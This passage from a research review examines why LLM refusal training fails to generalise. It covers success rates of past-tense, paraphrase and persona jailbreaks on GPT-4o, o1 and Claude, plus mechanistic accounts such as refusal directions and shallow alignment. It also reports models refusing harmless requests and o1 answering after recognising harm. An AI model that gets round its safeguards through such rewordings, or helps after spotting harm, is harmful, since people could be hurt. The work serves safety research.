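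GPT-4o's result after 20 attempts was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65% with the Llama judge. Some of the gap is probably because the Llama judge's instructions count an answer as harmful only if it gives specific harmful details. GPT-4 also seems to flag slightly too many answers. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) compared judges on 300 human-labelled examples. GPT-4, with the same instructions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used, wrongly flagged 17% of the acceptable answers and missed 2% of the harmful ones. The Llama judge wrongly flagged 12% and missed 5.5%. The true rate for GPT-4o is therefore probably below 88%, but even 65% would be a very large increase from 1%.

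The phrase list made mistakes in both directions. It counted 13% of direct requests to GPT-4o as successful, while both model judges counted 1%, presumably because some refusals used wording that wasn't on the list. For past-tense requests it counted fewer successes than the GPT-4 judge did, so there were at least 15 requests where it classed an answer as a refusal and GPT-4 classed it as a success. This could happen when an answer opens with a warning and then helps.

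#### Why the rate stopped at 88%

If every request had a 57% chance of success on each independent attempt, 98.5% of the requests would succeed within five attempts and practically all of them within 20. The actual success rate began to level off after about ten attempts. Twelve requests failed on all 20, which suggests that a minority are much more resistant than the rest.

Those 12 requests might also get through with more attempts. If the chances of success follow the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used, the figures of 57% and 88% imply a success rate of about 94% after 100 attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion made 100 attempts per request on 50 AdvBench requests and succeeded on all 50. But AdvBench is repetitive, and many of its requests are for general know-how, which this attack is good at getting. It may therefore contain fewer requests on which the attack fails.

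For most of the models, the attack nearly always succeeded on requests about hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions. It succeeded less often on harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more conspicuous words, and that a model can learn to refuse when those words appear. They also noticed that the attack struggled with very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event. This suggests another explanation, which is that someone who wants harassment or disinformation wants the text itself, and a question about the past tends to get a description instead. Each category has only ten requests, so a single request changes the success rate by ten percentage points, and small differences between categories mean little.

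#### The future tense and the o1 models

Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, but they still got past GPT-4o's refusals for 61% of requests, as judged by GPT-4. The figure was 47% by the Llama judge and 52% by the phrase list. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense worked for 53% of requests and the future tense for 5%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat history as more innocent than plans. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Both could be true, since a model trained mostly to refuse requests about plans might learn to treat questions about the past as safer.

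The o1 models belong to the series of reasoning models that OpenAI trained on the text of its safety rules. Past-tense rewording still succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, even though OpenAI had also put filters in front of them. In the successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning often included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical.

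However, the o1 answers were often less useful to an attacker. Some gave general advice on writing a harmful article instead of writing one, and some left out the details of a recipe. The Llama judge, which checks for specifics, gave both o1 models an attack success rate of 50%, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the o1 models did not refuse much more often but revealed less when they answered. An attack success rate that counts every answer as either harmful or harmless largely hides that improvement.

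### Asking related questions

Addepalli and colleagues at Google DeepMind began with the same 100 JailbreakBench requests. For each one, they generated about 1,000 questions related in meaning, working from prohibited answers instead of the request's wording. The questions therefore included details that the original request lacked. Where the request asked for a finished product, such as a program or a social media post, the question often asked about one aspect of it. For comparison, the team also had a model write about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request.

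GPT-4o refused all 100 original requests when asked once. When the team asked each one 100 times, with some randomness in the answers, only three requests ever got a prohibited answer. This also shows that repetition alone would explain very little of the rise to 88% in the past-tense study. The team then sent each related question and paraphrase once, with the randomness turned off.

| Sent to GPT-4o | Requests with at least 1 success | At least 10 | At least 100 | Average successes per request |
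|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 related questions per request | 89% | 68% | 8% | 36.2 |
| About 1,000 paraphrases per request | 67% | 38% | 6% | 22.5 |

#### What "over 90%" counts

People sometimes quote a higher figure from a talk, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, in which Addepalli (2025) said that GPT-4o's attack success rate had gone from zero to more than 90%. The paper's figure is 89%, which is the share of original requests for which at least one of roughly 1,000 related questions got a prohibited answer. The written summary published with the talk incorrectly states that GPT-4o complied with over 90% of the reworded requests, when it complied with about 3.6% of them.

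The 89% could include false alarms by the judge. Each request was tried 1,000 times, so a judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 1,000 would report at least one success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave prohibited help. The judge, GPT-4o mini, wrongly flagged 10.5% of the acceptable answers in the 300 labelled examples. Its false-alarm rate in this test must have been much lower, since it flagged only 3.6% of all answers. Still, some of the 21 requests with one to nine reported successes may have had only false alarms. The 68% of requests with ten or more successes are firmer evidence. The judge also missed 23% of the harmful answers in the labelled set, so it may have overlooked some real successes.

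The team's definition of success is also looser than the one in the past-tense study. Their judge considers the answer together with the related question, not the original request, so a harmful answer about one aspect of a crime can count as a success even if it falls well short of the original request. An attacker could combine several such answers into something more useful, but the team did not test this.

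The 1,000 questions came from an average of only about 26 different prohibited answers per request, so many of them were probably about the same few details.

#### In distribution or out of it?

Addepalli and colleagues call their experiment a test of in-distribution generalisation, because the questions look like things people might ordinarily type. Nothing in them tries to talk the model out of refusing, and the team did not adjust them after seeing the target model's answers. Formally, the questions allowed for an original request *x* are

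$$\mathcal{T}_{x,\varepsilon}=\{x' \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}} : 1-\cos(\text{Enc}(x),\text{Enc}(x'))<\varepsilon\}$$

where 𝒟<sub>nat</sub> is the set of natural prompts. Enc is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts mean nearly the same thing. The limit ε sets how far a question may stray from the original.

The team has reasonable evidence that the questions are natural. They average 101 characters, compared with 86 for the original requests and about 500 for an attack in which another model keeps revising the request. Their wording is also almost as predictable to a language model as that of the originals. The team suggests that the original requests may have been in the training data of GPT-4o and other recent models, because those models refuse them so consistently. This is only a guess, since models that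 generalise well would refuse them just as consistently.

"In distribution" here refers to the ordinary text that models learn from and users write, not to the much smaller set of examples used in refusal training. The team's explanation is that the added details take the questions into areas that safety training may never have covered. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell as the questions got closer in meaning to the original request, which fits that explanation. It was still close to 80% at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

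Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe past-tense requests as out of distribution relative to refusal examples, although these requests are ordinary English too. They support the claim with a retraining experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two papers agree more than their different labels suggest, because in both the model refuses a request and then answers a natural question similar to it. No one outside OpenAI can check how similar either question is to GPT-4o's safety data.

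### Making small changes to refused requests

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested whether GPT-4o would still refuse requests after they were reworded. The study covers jailbreaks, in which the user makes the harmful request, although its title refers to prompt injection. Heverin wrote 65 requests for malicious material such as ransom notes, programs that record keystrokes and other malware, and checked that GPT-4o refused each one. Each request had 25 variants, for a total of 1,625. The variants gave the model a role, changed how much detail the request asked for, added limits, made the request hypothetical or made it more abstract. Heverin did not adapt them to the model's answers, and coded each answer by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

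GPT-4o refused 1,554 of the 1,625 reworded requests. It complied fully with 3.38% and partly with 0.98%, a total of 71 requests (4.37%). For 18 of the 65 original requests (27.7%), at least one rewording got past the refusal.

The 71 failures were concentrated in 18 of the 65 requests, which failed on an average of four of their 25 variants. The other 47 requests never failed. If every variant had been equally likely to fail, about 67% of the requests would have failed at least once. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, showed the same pattern. It complied at least partly with 5.28% of the variants, and 31.8% of the requests failed at least once, compared with the roughly 74% expected if failures had been spread evenly.

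Heverin also measured instability with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

$$H=-\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j$$

Here *q<sub>j</sub>* is the share of answers in each of the three categories. Entropy is zero when every answer is in the same category and about 1.58 when the three categories are equally common. Over all the variants, it was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. Calculating entropy separately for each request shows the clustering of failures, which the overall figure can't show because it would be the same if they were spread evenly. The median request had an entropy of zero with both models, so for at least half of the requests, all 25 variants got the same outcome.

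GPT-4o's compliance depended more on the material requested than on how Heverin changed the request. It complied at least partly with 16.0% of the variants asking for ransomware text, 6.7% of those asking for keystroke-recording code and none of those asking for other malware code. The kind of change had a small effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1. Heverin reports that the difference between kinds of material remained after accounting for the relatedness of variants of the same request. However, the groups may be very small. 16.0% is exactly four out of 25, so the variants of a single request could produce that rate.

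Hacking requests were among the easiest to get answered when put in the past tense. The malware result looks like the opposite, possibly because a question about the past invites an explanation of how people did something, while Heverin's requests were for working code. GPT-4o might explain an attack and still refuse to write the program. Neither study supports a general ranking of safe and unsafe subjects.

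Two features of Heverin's design affect the 4.37%. Some changes made the request milder, for instance by asking for a high-level description without practical steps, and answering a milder request isn't always a failure. Heverin also did not send each unchanged request 25 times for comparison, so a few of the failures may have come from randomness in the model's answers. However, the team at Google DeepMind found that repeating a request unchanged rarely got GPT-4o to answer it.

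### Average and worst-case safety

The three studies disagree much less once the success rate per attempt is separated from the share of requests that ever fail.

| Change to the request | Attempts per request | Success per attempt | Requests broken at least once | Expected if all requests were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 20 | 57% (first attempt) | 88% | almost 100% |
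| Related questions (Addepalli and colleagues) | about 1,000 | 3.6% | 89% | almost 100% |
| Paraphrases (Addepalli and colleagues) | about 1,000 | 2.2% | 67% | almost 100% |
| Small changes (Heverin) | 25 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 67% |

Someone who rephrases a refused request once, without any particular method, will probably get another refusal from GPT-4o. In the last three rows, the chance of getting past the refusal is between 2% and 5%, which fairly describes GPT-4o's average safety near a request it refuses. The fourth column matters more for someone who keeps trying, and its results are much worse.

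The number of attempts could explain most of the difference between Heverin's 27.7% and the 89% for related questions. An attacker who picked 25 of the related questions at random for each request would break at most about 60% of the requests, and fewer than that because the successes are clearly clustered. The subjects also differ, since Heverin tested only malicious software and related text.

Putting requests in the past tense succeeded about 25 times as often per attempt as plain paraphrasing, on the same 100 requests. The two teams used different judges and different amounts of randomness, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap. GPT-4o's refusals carried over fairly well to new wording in general, but very badly to the past tense. An average over many rewordings would hide this weakness, because historical questions would be only a small part of the mix.

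Clustering also makes fragile requests hard to find. If Heverin had tried only one random variant of each request, the test would have turned up about three failures on average, and most of the 18 fragile requests would have looked safe. To find such requests, a developer has to try many variants of each request and think of changes, like using the past tense, that are unusually good at getting past refusals.

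### Other versions and later models

None of the three studies covers every version of GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it in the summer of 2024, almost certainly using the original May snapshot. The other two studies give only the name "GPT-4o", so their results could come from a different version. The newest model in any of the three is GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and only Heverin tested it. The studies therefore can't show how GPT-5 or later models respond to the same rewordings.

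Reasoning models tended to resist disguised requests better, but rewording in the past tense still worked on some of them. In a joint testing exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) tried 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, including the past tense. GPT-4o was still vulnerable more than a year after its release. OpenAI wrote that the past tense fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "much more consistently" than o3, a reasoning model that came after o1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the disguises, but were more vulnerable to the past tense than to any other. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried ten attacks, including the past tense, on 630 requests about 76 kinds of crime. Across all ten attacks combined, o1 and o3-mini were the most robust of the OpenAI models they tested.

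OpenAI checked many of the answers by hand and found that its automatic judge had made a substantial number of mistakes, especially with the Claude models. Requests reworded in the past tense are even harder to judge because some historical questions deserve an answer. In one of the failures OpenAI published, Claude Opus 4 described how people promoted racism in the past, listing segregation laws, propaganda and false science, much as a school history book would. In another, o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, explained in practical detail how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors. Someone could still use the second answer to deceive inspectors, but a model that refused to give the first would be of little use to a history student.

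## Why does refusal not carry over to unfamiliar requests?

If a model refuses a request but answers the same request reworded in the past tense, it has not learned the rule its developer intended. Researchers disagree about what it has learned instead and where the refusal fails. Most of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's parameters.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

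In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed that refusal fails for two separate reasons, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. When objectives compete, another behaviour that training rewarded, such as following instructions or continuing a text plausibly, outweighs refusal. When generalisation is mismatched, safety training never covered that kind of request, so refusal fails even without a competing objective.

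*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tests both ideas on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 32 harmful requests, using hand-labelled answers. It builds attacks from each idea, then changes the part that should make them work if the idea is correct.

To test competing objectives, the researchers told GPT-4 to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement. Models learn to follow harmless-looking instructions like this one, and text that begins with agreement seldom turns into a refusal. GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack forbade the usual wording of refusals and succeeded on 25% of requests. When the researchers reversed its rules to invite apologies and disclaimers, the attack never succeeded. Both comparisons changed only the content of the instructions about wording,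 so the results support competing objectives as an explanation fairly well, although the counts are small.

The evidence for mismatched generalisation is less clear, because the main example given by Wei and colleagues seems to depend partly on how the answer begins. GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 34% of requests when both the request and the answer were in a computer encoding, but to only 9% when just the request was encoded. If unfamiliar input were the whole cause, the form of the answer should matter much less. Wei and colleagues suggest that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, as it does when an attack dictates the opening.

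The strongest attack combined techniques based on competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. It succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude, and on 93% and 87% of a further 317 requests. These results show that combining techniques is effective, but not which cause was responsible. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* also uses combined attacks to test mismatched generalisation, on the theory that a model can resist each technique separately and still fail when they are combined. But combining techniques can also add pressure against refusing, so competing objectives would explain a success just as well.

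### Would larger models solve the problem?

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would cure neither problem. They traced competing objectives to the quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, a common form is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

Here *r* is the reward, π is the model in training, π<sub>0</sub> is the model before this stage, and KL measures how far apart their answers are. The penalty, with weight β, stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The ideal solution is

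$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a refusal earns 10β more reward than a harmful answer. Training then divides the odds of the harmful answer by *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. The final odds still depend on the original ones, so an attack can succeed by using a prompt that would have made the harmful answer far more likely before this training. Adding parameters to the model doesn't remove this trade-off.

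Scale can make mismatched generalisation worse, because larger models gain abilities that safety training has to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not decode the encoded requests, and 91% of its answers were neither clear refusals nor relevant help. GPT-4 could decode them, and gave prohibited answers to about a third. However, a popular role-play attack succeeded less often with GPT-4 (75% of requests) than with GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). The two models also had different safety training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

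Training a model to refuse one kind of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. All the role-play attacks failed on Claude v1.3, probably because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, but it also refused a harmless question set inside the same role play. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks got the model to give a prohibited answer.

### Refusal as a shortcut

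Claude's refusal of the harmless question suggests that it had learned to react to the role play itself. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, argue that refusal training encourages shortcuts like this. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They started from versions without chat training, so they knew which safety examples they had added. Their larger training set paired 5,000 direct harmful requests with plain refusals, and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers written by GPT-4o.

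The trained models refused nearly all direct requests but often answered disguised ones. To find out whether they could refuse the disguised requests at all, the researchers drew up to 128 answers to each, with some randomness, and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was harmful. If request *i* has a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of getting a harmful answer on each attempt, and attempts are independent, the expected success rate over *n* requests after *N* attempts is

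$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^N$$

This reverses the usual measure, in which an attacker needs only one harmful answer to succeed. In the table, "refusals" means ordinary refusal training and "reasoning" means the researchers' remedy.

| Request | 8B, refusals: single answer | 8B, refusals: all 64 answers harmful | 8B, reasoning: single answer | 70B, refusals: single answer | 70B, reasoning: single answer |
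|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Role play and similar prompts from the web | 45.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| Pretence of talking in code | 58.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| Persuasion | 92.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

For most disguised requests, at least one of the 8B model's 64 answers was safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models already have the knowledge they need to refuse, but that refusal training doesn't lead them to use it reliably.

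This is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks. The rate has to fall as *N* grows unless some requests always get harmful answers. A model that refused at random half the time would almost certainly produce a safe answer in 64 attempts, without recognising that the request was harmful. Mistakes by the judge also accumulate over repeated answers, and here they make the model look safer than it is. A useful control would be to disguise harmless requests in the same ways and measure how often the model refuses them. Unreliable knowledge also doesn't easily explain the requests that got 64 harmful answers in a row, which include a fifth of the past-tense requests.

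The experiment gives clearer evidence that more refusal examples don't necessarily help. Compared with a training set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests, the larger set reduced the 8B model's failure rate on past-tense requests from 66% to 50%, but increased it on role play, pretended code and persuasion. The 70B model did better than the 8B model on the past tense and persuasion, but worse on role play and pretended code. This fits the view that scale alone doesn't solve the problem, although the researchers used a different fine-tuning method for each size.

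#### The domain-adaptation analysis

Wang and colleagues explain the failures with a result from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. In informal terms,

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}+d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}})+\lambda$$

The left side is the failure rate on disguised requests. The right side has three terms: the failure rate on requests like those in training, the distance between the two kinds of request in the model's internal representations, and an error that training can't remove. Refusal training had already made the failure rate on familiar requests small, so the researchers looked at the distance.

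In plots of the model's internal activity, direct harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones. Disguised harmful requests were mixed with the harmless ones, away from the direct harmful ones. In models trained by two rival methods that act directly on internal activity, both kinds of harmful request were separate from harmless ones. These results would be expected if plain refusals had taught the first model a superficial cue. But the inequality sets only an upper limit on failures, so a large distance allows failures but doesn't prove that it caused them. The researchers also judged the distance by eye from the plots.

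#### Training the model to reason first

Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, a proposed remedy, replaces plain refusals with worked reasoning. GPT-4o receives each harmful request with guidelines to reason in steps, reflect on whether the steps are safe, score them from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. Two other models filter out responses that don't follow the guidelines or don't refuse. The Llama models then train on the reasoning and answers without seeing the guidelines, so they have to learn to reason this way unprompted. Averaged over the four disguises, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B model and from 69% to 15% for the 70B model.

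Training on step-by-step reasoning alone did little to stop role-play attacks. In a smaller experiment, they succeeded 30% of the time after this training, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. Adding reflection reduced the rate to 11%, and then tying the answer to the safety score reduced it to 4.5%. In one published example, a model trained with reflection but without that last step correctly gave its own draft the lowest possible safety score, but still produced the harmful answer.

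The reasoning method has limits. When an attacker model kept rewriting the requests, 68% succeeded against the 8B reasoning model. This fell to 14% once the researchers added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios, which they wrote after seeing which requests had worked. The same guideline made no difference to the 8B model with ordinary refusal training. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time against the reasoning method and 2% to 4% against two rival methods that don't teach explicit reasoning. A lack of reasoning therefore can't be the only reason refusals fail to generalise. Wang and colleagues checked that their models remained useful at coding, mathematics and tool use, but these tests don't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

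### Signals of harm and refusal inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The difference between two averages is a direction in the space of activations. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, they found one such direction that strongly affected refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

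One jailbreak adds a string of odd characters to a request. In a test on a small Qwen model, one such string weakened the refusal signal to about its level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. Parts of the network that normally drew on the harmful instruction drew on the string instead. The test covered only one string and one model, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also reports that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal signal.

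Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a common effect across different jailbreaks on four open-weight models. They calculated the average change that each kind of jailbreak made to the activations, then subtracted that change while the model processed other kinds. All the test attacks had originally succeeded, but after the subtraction their average success rate was below 14%, whichever kind of jailbreak the change came from. Subtracting a random change of the same size left the rate at 57% to 71%. Changes calculated from attacks based on competing objectives also worked against attacks based on mismatched generalisation, and vice versa, so the two causes may lead to a similar internal state. Because the test requests were all harmful, part of the effect may be a general push towards refusal.

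Most of the effective jailbreaks also weakened an internal signal of harmfulness, but those that weakened it most were not the most successful. One role-play attack succeeded on 97% of requests to a Qwen model while reducing the signal relatively little. A weaker signal therefore can't explain every jailbreak.

Building on work by Zhao and colleagues, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness and refusal separately in *HARC*. They read the harm signal at the end of the user's request and the refusal signal just before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, three successful attacks affected these signals differently.

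| What the attack changes | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Has an attacker model reword the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack looks like a case of competing objectives, because the model detects the harm and still doesn't refuse. The code attack looks like mismatched generalisation, because the model barely detects the harm. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway, which should not happen if that signal determines whether the model refuses.

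Once the model began to answer, the harm signal returned strongly for the persona and reworded requests, and more weakly for the code. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) similarly reports that signs of harm in the activations become clearer as a harmful answer continues. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model is already committed to the answer by then.

Later work suggests that a single refusal direction is too simple an explanation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or lack of ability. The refusal directions for these sets differed considerably, but adding any one of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. When the researchers removed the safety direction, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the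 requests in the sets unrelated to safety. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that one direction predicted only weakly whether a model would refuse, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor using all the activations scored about 0.85.

A signal that predicts harmful text may not be a judgement that answering would be wrong. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the "refusal direction" they found in models' activations might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

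### The first words of an answer

Safety training appears to mainly affect how an answer begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma chat models with the same models before safety training. They gave both versions prewritten harmful answers and measured how much the versions' predictions differed at each point. The predictions differed greatly over the first few word fragments and much less after that, a pattern the researchers call shallow safety alignment.

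The first words of an answer influence the rest so strongly that even a model without safety training can look safe if it starts with the right ones. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. Making each answer start with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal reduced that to 2.1%. When the chat models' answers were made to start with the first part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than 50%.

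Ordinary training methods tend to teach a model to refuse at the start of an answer, but not to stop once it has begun a harmful one. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening, so it seldom receives a penalty for continuing one.

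Shallow training helps explain why an instruction to open with agreement worked on GPT-4, and why the harm signal returns too late to stop an answer. It doesn't explain why a model starts answering an unfamiliar request instead of refusing. A question in the past tense, for example, doesn't tell the model how to begin. Training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th word fragments.

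### What "unpreventable" means in the statistical argument

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue mathematically that jailbreaking is "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions". They split a request into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker can change only the query. The argument makes three main assumptions:

- The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
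- After safety training, the model still gives mostly meaningful answers, and harmful ones remain possible.
- By changing the query, the attacker can move the model's probabilities towards harmful answers by up to a distance ε.

A query counts as a jailbreak if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to at least a threshold *p*, which can be very small. With *p* = 0.001, a query that gets one harmful answer in a thousand attempts is enough. Su and colleagues treat training as a random draw from the models it might have produced. The probability that the attacker can jailbreak the resulting model is then at least

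$$1-\gamma_s\left(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\right),\qquad a_\epsilon=a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1}$$

where *n* is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The quantity *a* is larger when more of the possible answers are harmful. Φ(*a*<sub>ε</sub>) therefore approaches 1 as harmful answers become more numerous or the attacker becomes stronger. The factor γ<sub>s</sub> measures how densely training concentrates models in the safe region beyond the attacker's reach, compared with spreading them evenly over every possible set of probabilities.

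The attacker's guaranteed chance of success depends heavily on γ<sub>s</sub>. If Φ(*a*<sub>ε</sub>) is 0.99, the chance is at least 99% when γ<sub>s</sub> is 1 and at least 50% when γ<sub>s</sub> is 50. When γ<sub>s</sub> is 100 or more, the formula guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues say the result holds as long as training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe area. Safety training is meant to produce that concentration, and with thousands of possible answers, even a modest amount could push γ<sub>s</sub> far above 100.

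"Unpreventable" therefore means that, under these assumptions, a successful wording probably exists. The theorem doesn't show that an attacker could find it easily, that it would work for other requests, or that the answer would be useful. It covers only the model's answers, not a separate filter that could block them.

The assumption that harmful answers remain possible fits the reward formula above, which never reduces a possible answer's probability to zero. Su and colleagues changed the penalty in that formula so that, for a harmful request, it kept the model close to the earlier model's answers to a safer version of the request. Across direct requests and ten attacks, this reduced the average success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on AdvBench. The original penalty probably contributed to the failures, but most of them remained after the change.

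### Inner misalignment or patchy rules?

The online essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that jailbreaks are a clear example of inner misalignment, which means that a model has learned a different goal from the one its developers intended. It focuses on plainly harmful requests, such as those for nerve-agent recipes. Developers consistently train models to refuse these requests, and a model that has read much of the internet should be able to tell that answering is wrong. Companies also have strong reasons to fix the problem, yet simple disguises still work. The essay concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm. It therefore disputes "alignment by default", the view that capable models will readily acquire simple human values because their training data is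 full of them.

One commenter replied that a language model can simulate many characters, so a role-play jailbreak replaces the well-behaved assistant with another character and leaves the assistant's values intact. The author answered that the safety of the whole system is what matters, and that alignment by default should also make the good character dominant. The same commenter argued that many jailbreaks are confidence tricks that describe circumstances in which helping would be right. A model that believes the false story is gullible, but its values may still be sound. This explains some attacks, but not those that tell no story, such as an encoded request or a question in the past tense.

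The claim that jailbroken models still detect harmful requests has only partial support. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, the harm signal was missing before the answer in two of the three attacks, though it returned during the answer. The model that gave its own draft the lowest safety score is a better example of a model detecting harm without refusing.

Patchy rule learning explains the same failures without a hidden goal. The model may have learned many partial rules about when to refuse, which cover some forms of request and miss others. If so, harmful requests should succeed where training left gaps, and models should refuse harmless requests that resemble the training examples. Claude v1.3's treatment of role play fits both predictions. A model with a hidden goal should show it across many situations, for example by steering conversations towards something nobody requested. Jailbroken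 models mostly do what the user asks, which their developers deliberately rewarded.

People disagree about whether jailbreaks show inner misalignment partly because they define the term differently. Jailbreaks are examples of it if the term covers any learned rule that differs from the intended one, but only weak evidence for it if the term means that the model pursues a goal of its own. They are stronger evidence against the view that models will be aligned by default, since even refusal, a simple and heavily trained rule, did not generalise reliably.

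### Which explanations fit together, and what would separate them?

Most of these explanations describe different stages of the same failure. A limited set of examples can teach the model a shortcut. An unfamiliar request may then not produce a strong harm signal, or the model's training to follow instructions may outweigh that signal. If the answer begins without a refusal, shallow safety training does little to stop the rest.

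The main unsettled question is whether the model fails to recognise the harm or recognises it and answers anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases, although they need opposite remedies. A model that fails to recognise the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that recognises it needs a stronger connection between recognition and refusal. The paper tried to settle the question by measuring activations, but withdrew the attempt because the instrument was not reliable enough.

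Several experiments could help to separate the explanations.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The harm signal is missing for disguised requests, and restoring it restores refusal | Mismatched generalisation |
| The harm signal is present, and giving less weight to instruction-following restores refusal | Competing objectives |
| Training on one disguise stops it but leaves unrelated disguises just as effective | Shortcuts or patchy rules |
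| Training the model to stop partway through harmful answers also defeats unfamiliar requests | Shallow safety training as a major cause |
| Unrelated jailbreaks reveal the same aim, which no user requested | Inner misalignment in the stronger sense |

Researchers would need to run these tests on a single model whose safety data is known, and include harmless requests disguised in the same ways. Without the harmless requests for comparison, a model that had only become more likely to refuse in general could look as if it had learned the intended rule.

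## Which kinds of human-written request get past refusals?

If a model has learned to refuse only requests that resemble its training examples, people should be able to get past its refusals by making a request look different or by giving the model a strong reason to answer. Human-written jailbreaks use both methods and fall into five broad families, though many combine several.

| Family | What it changes | Explanation that fits best |
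|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | Who is supposed to be speaking, or whether the events are real | Competing objectives |
| Persuasion and claimed authority | The social reasons for answering | Competing objectives |
| Codes, invented language rules and rare languages | The form of the text | Mismatched generalisation, perhaps with overload |
| Harm spread over several turns | How much of the harm appears in any one message | Both |
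| Long contexts filled with examples | What the model reads before the request | Both |

The past-tense questions that often got past GPT-4o's refusals don't fit neatly into any of these kinds, since they are short and plain and contain no argument.

### Role-play and fiction

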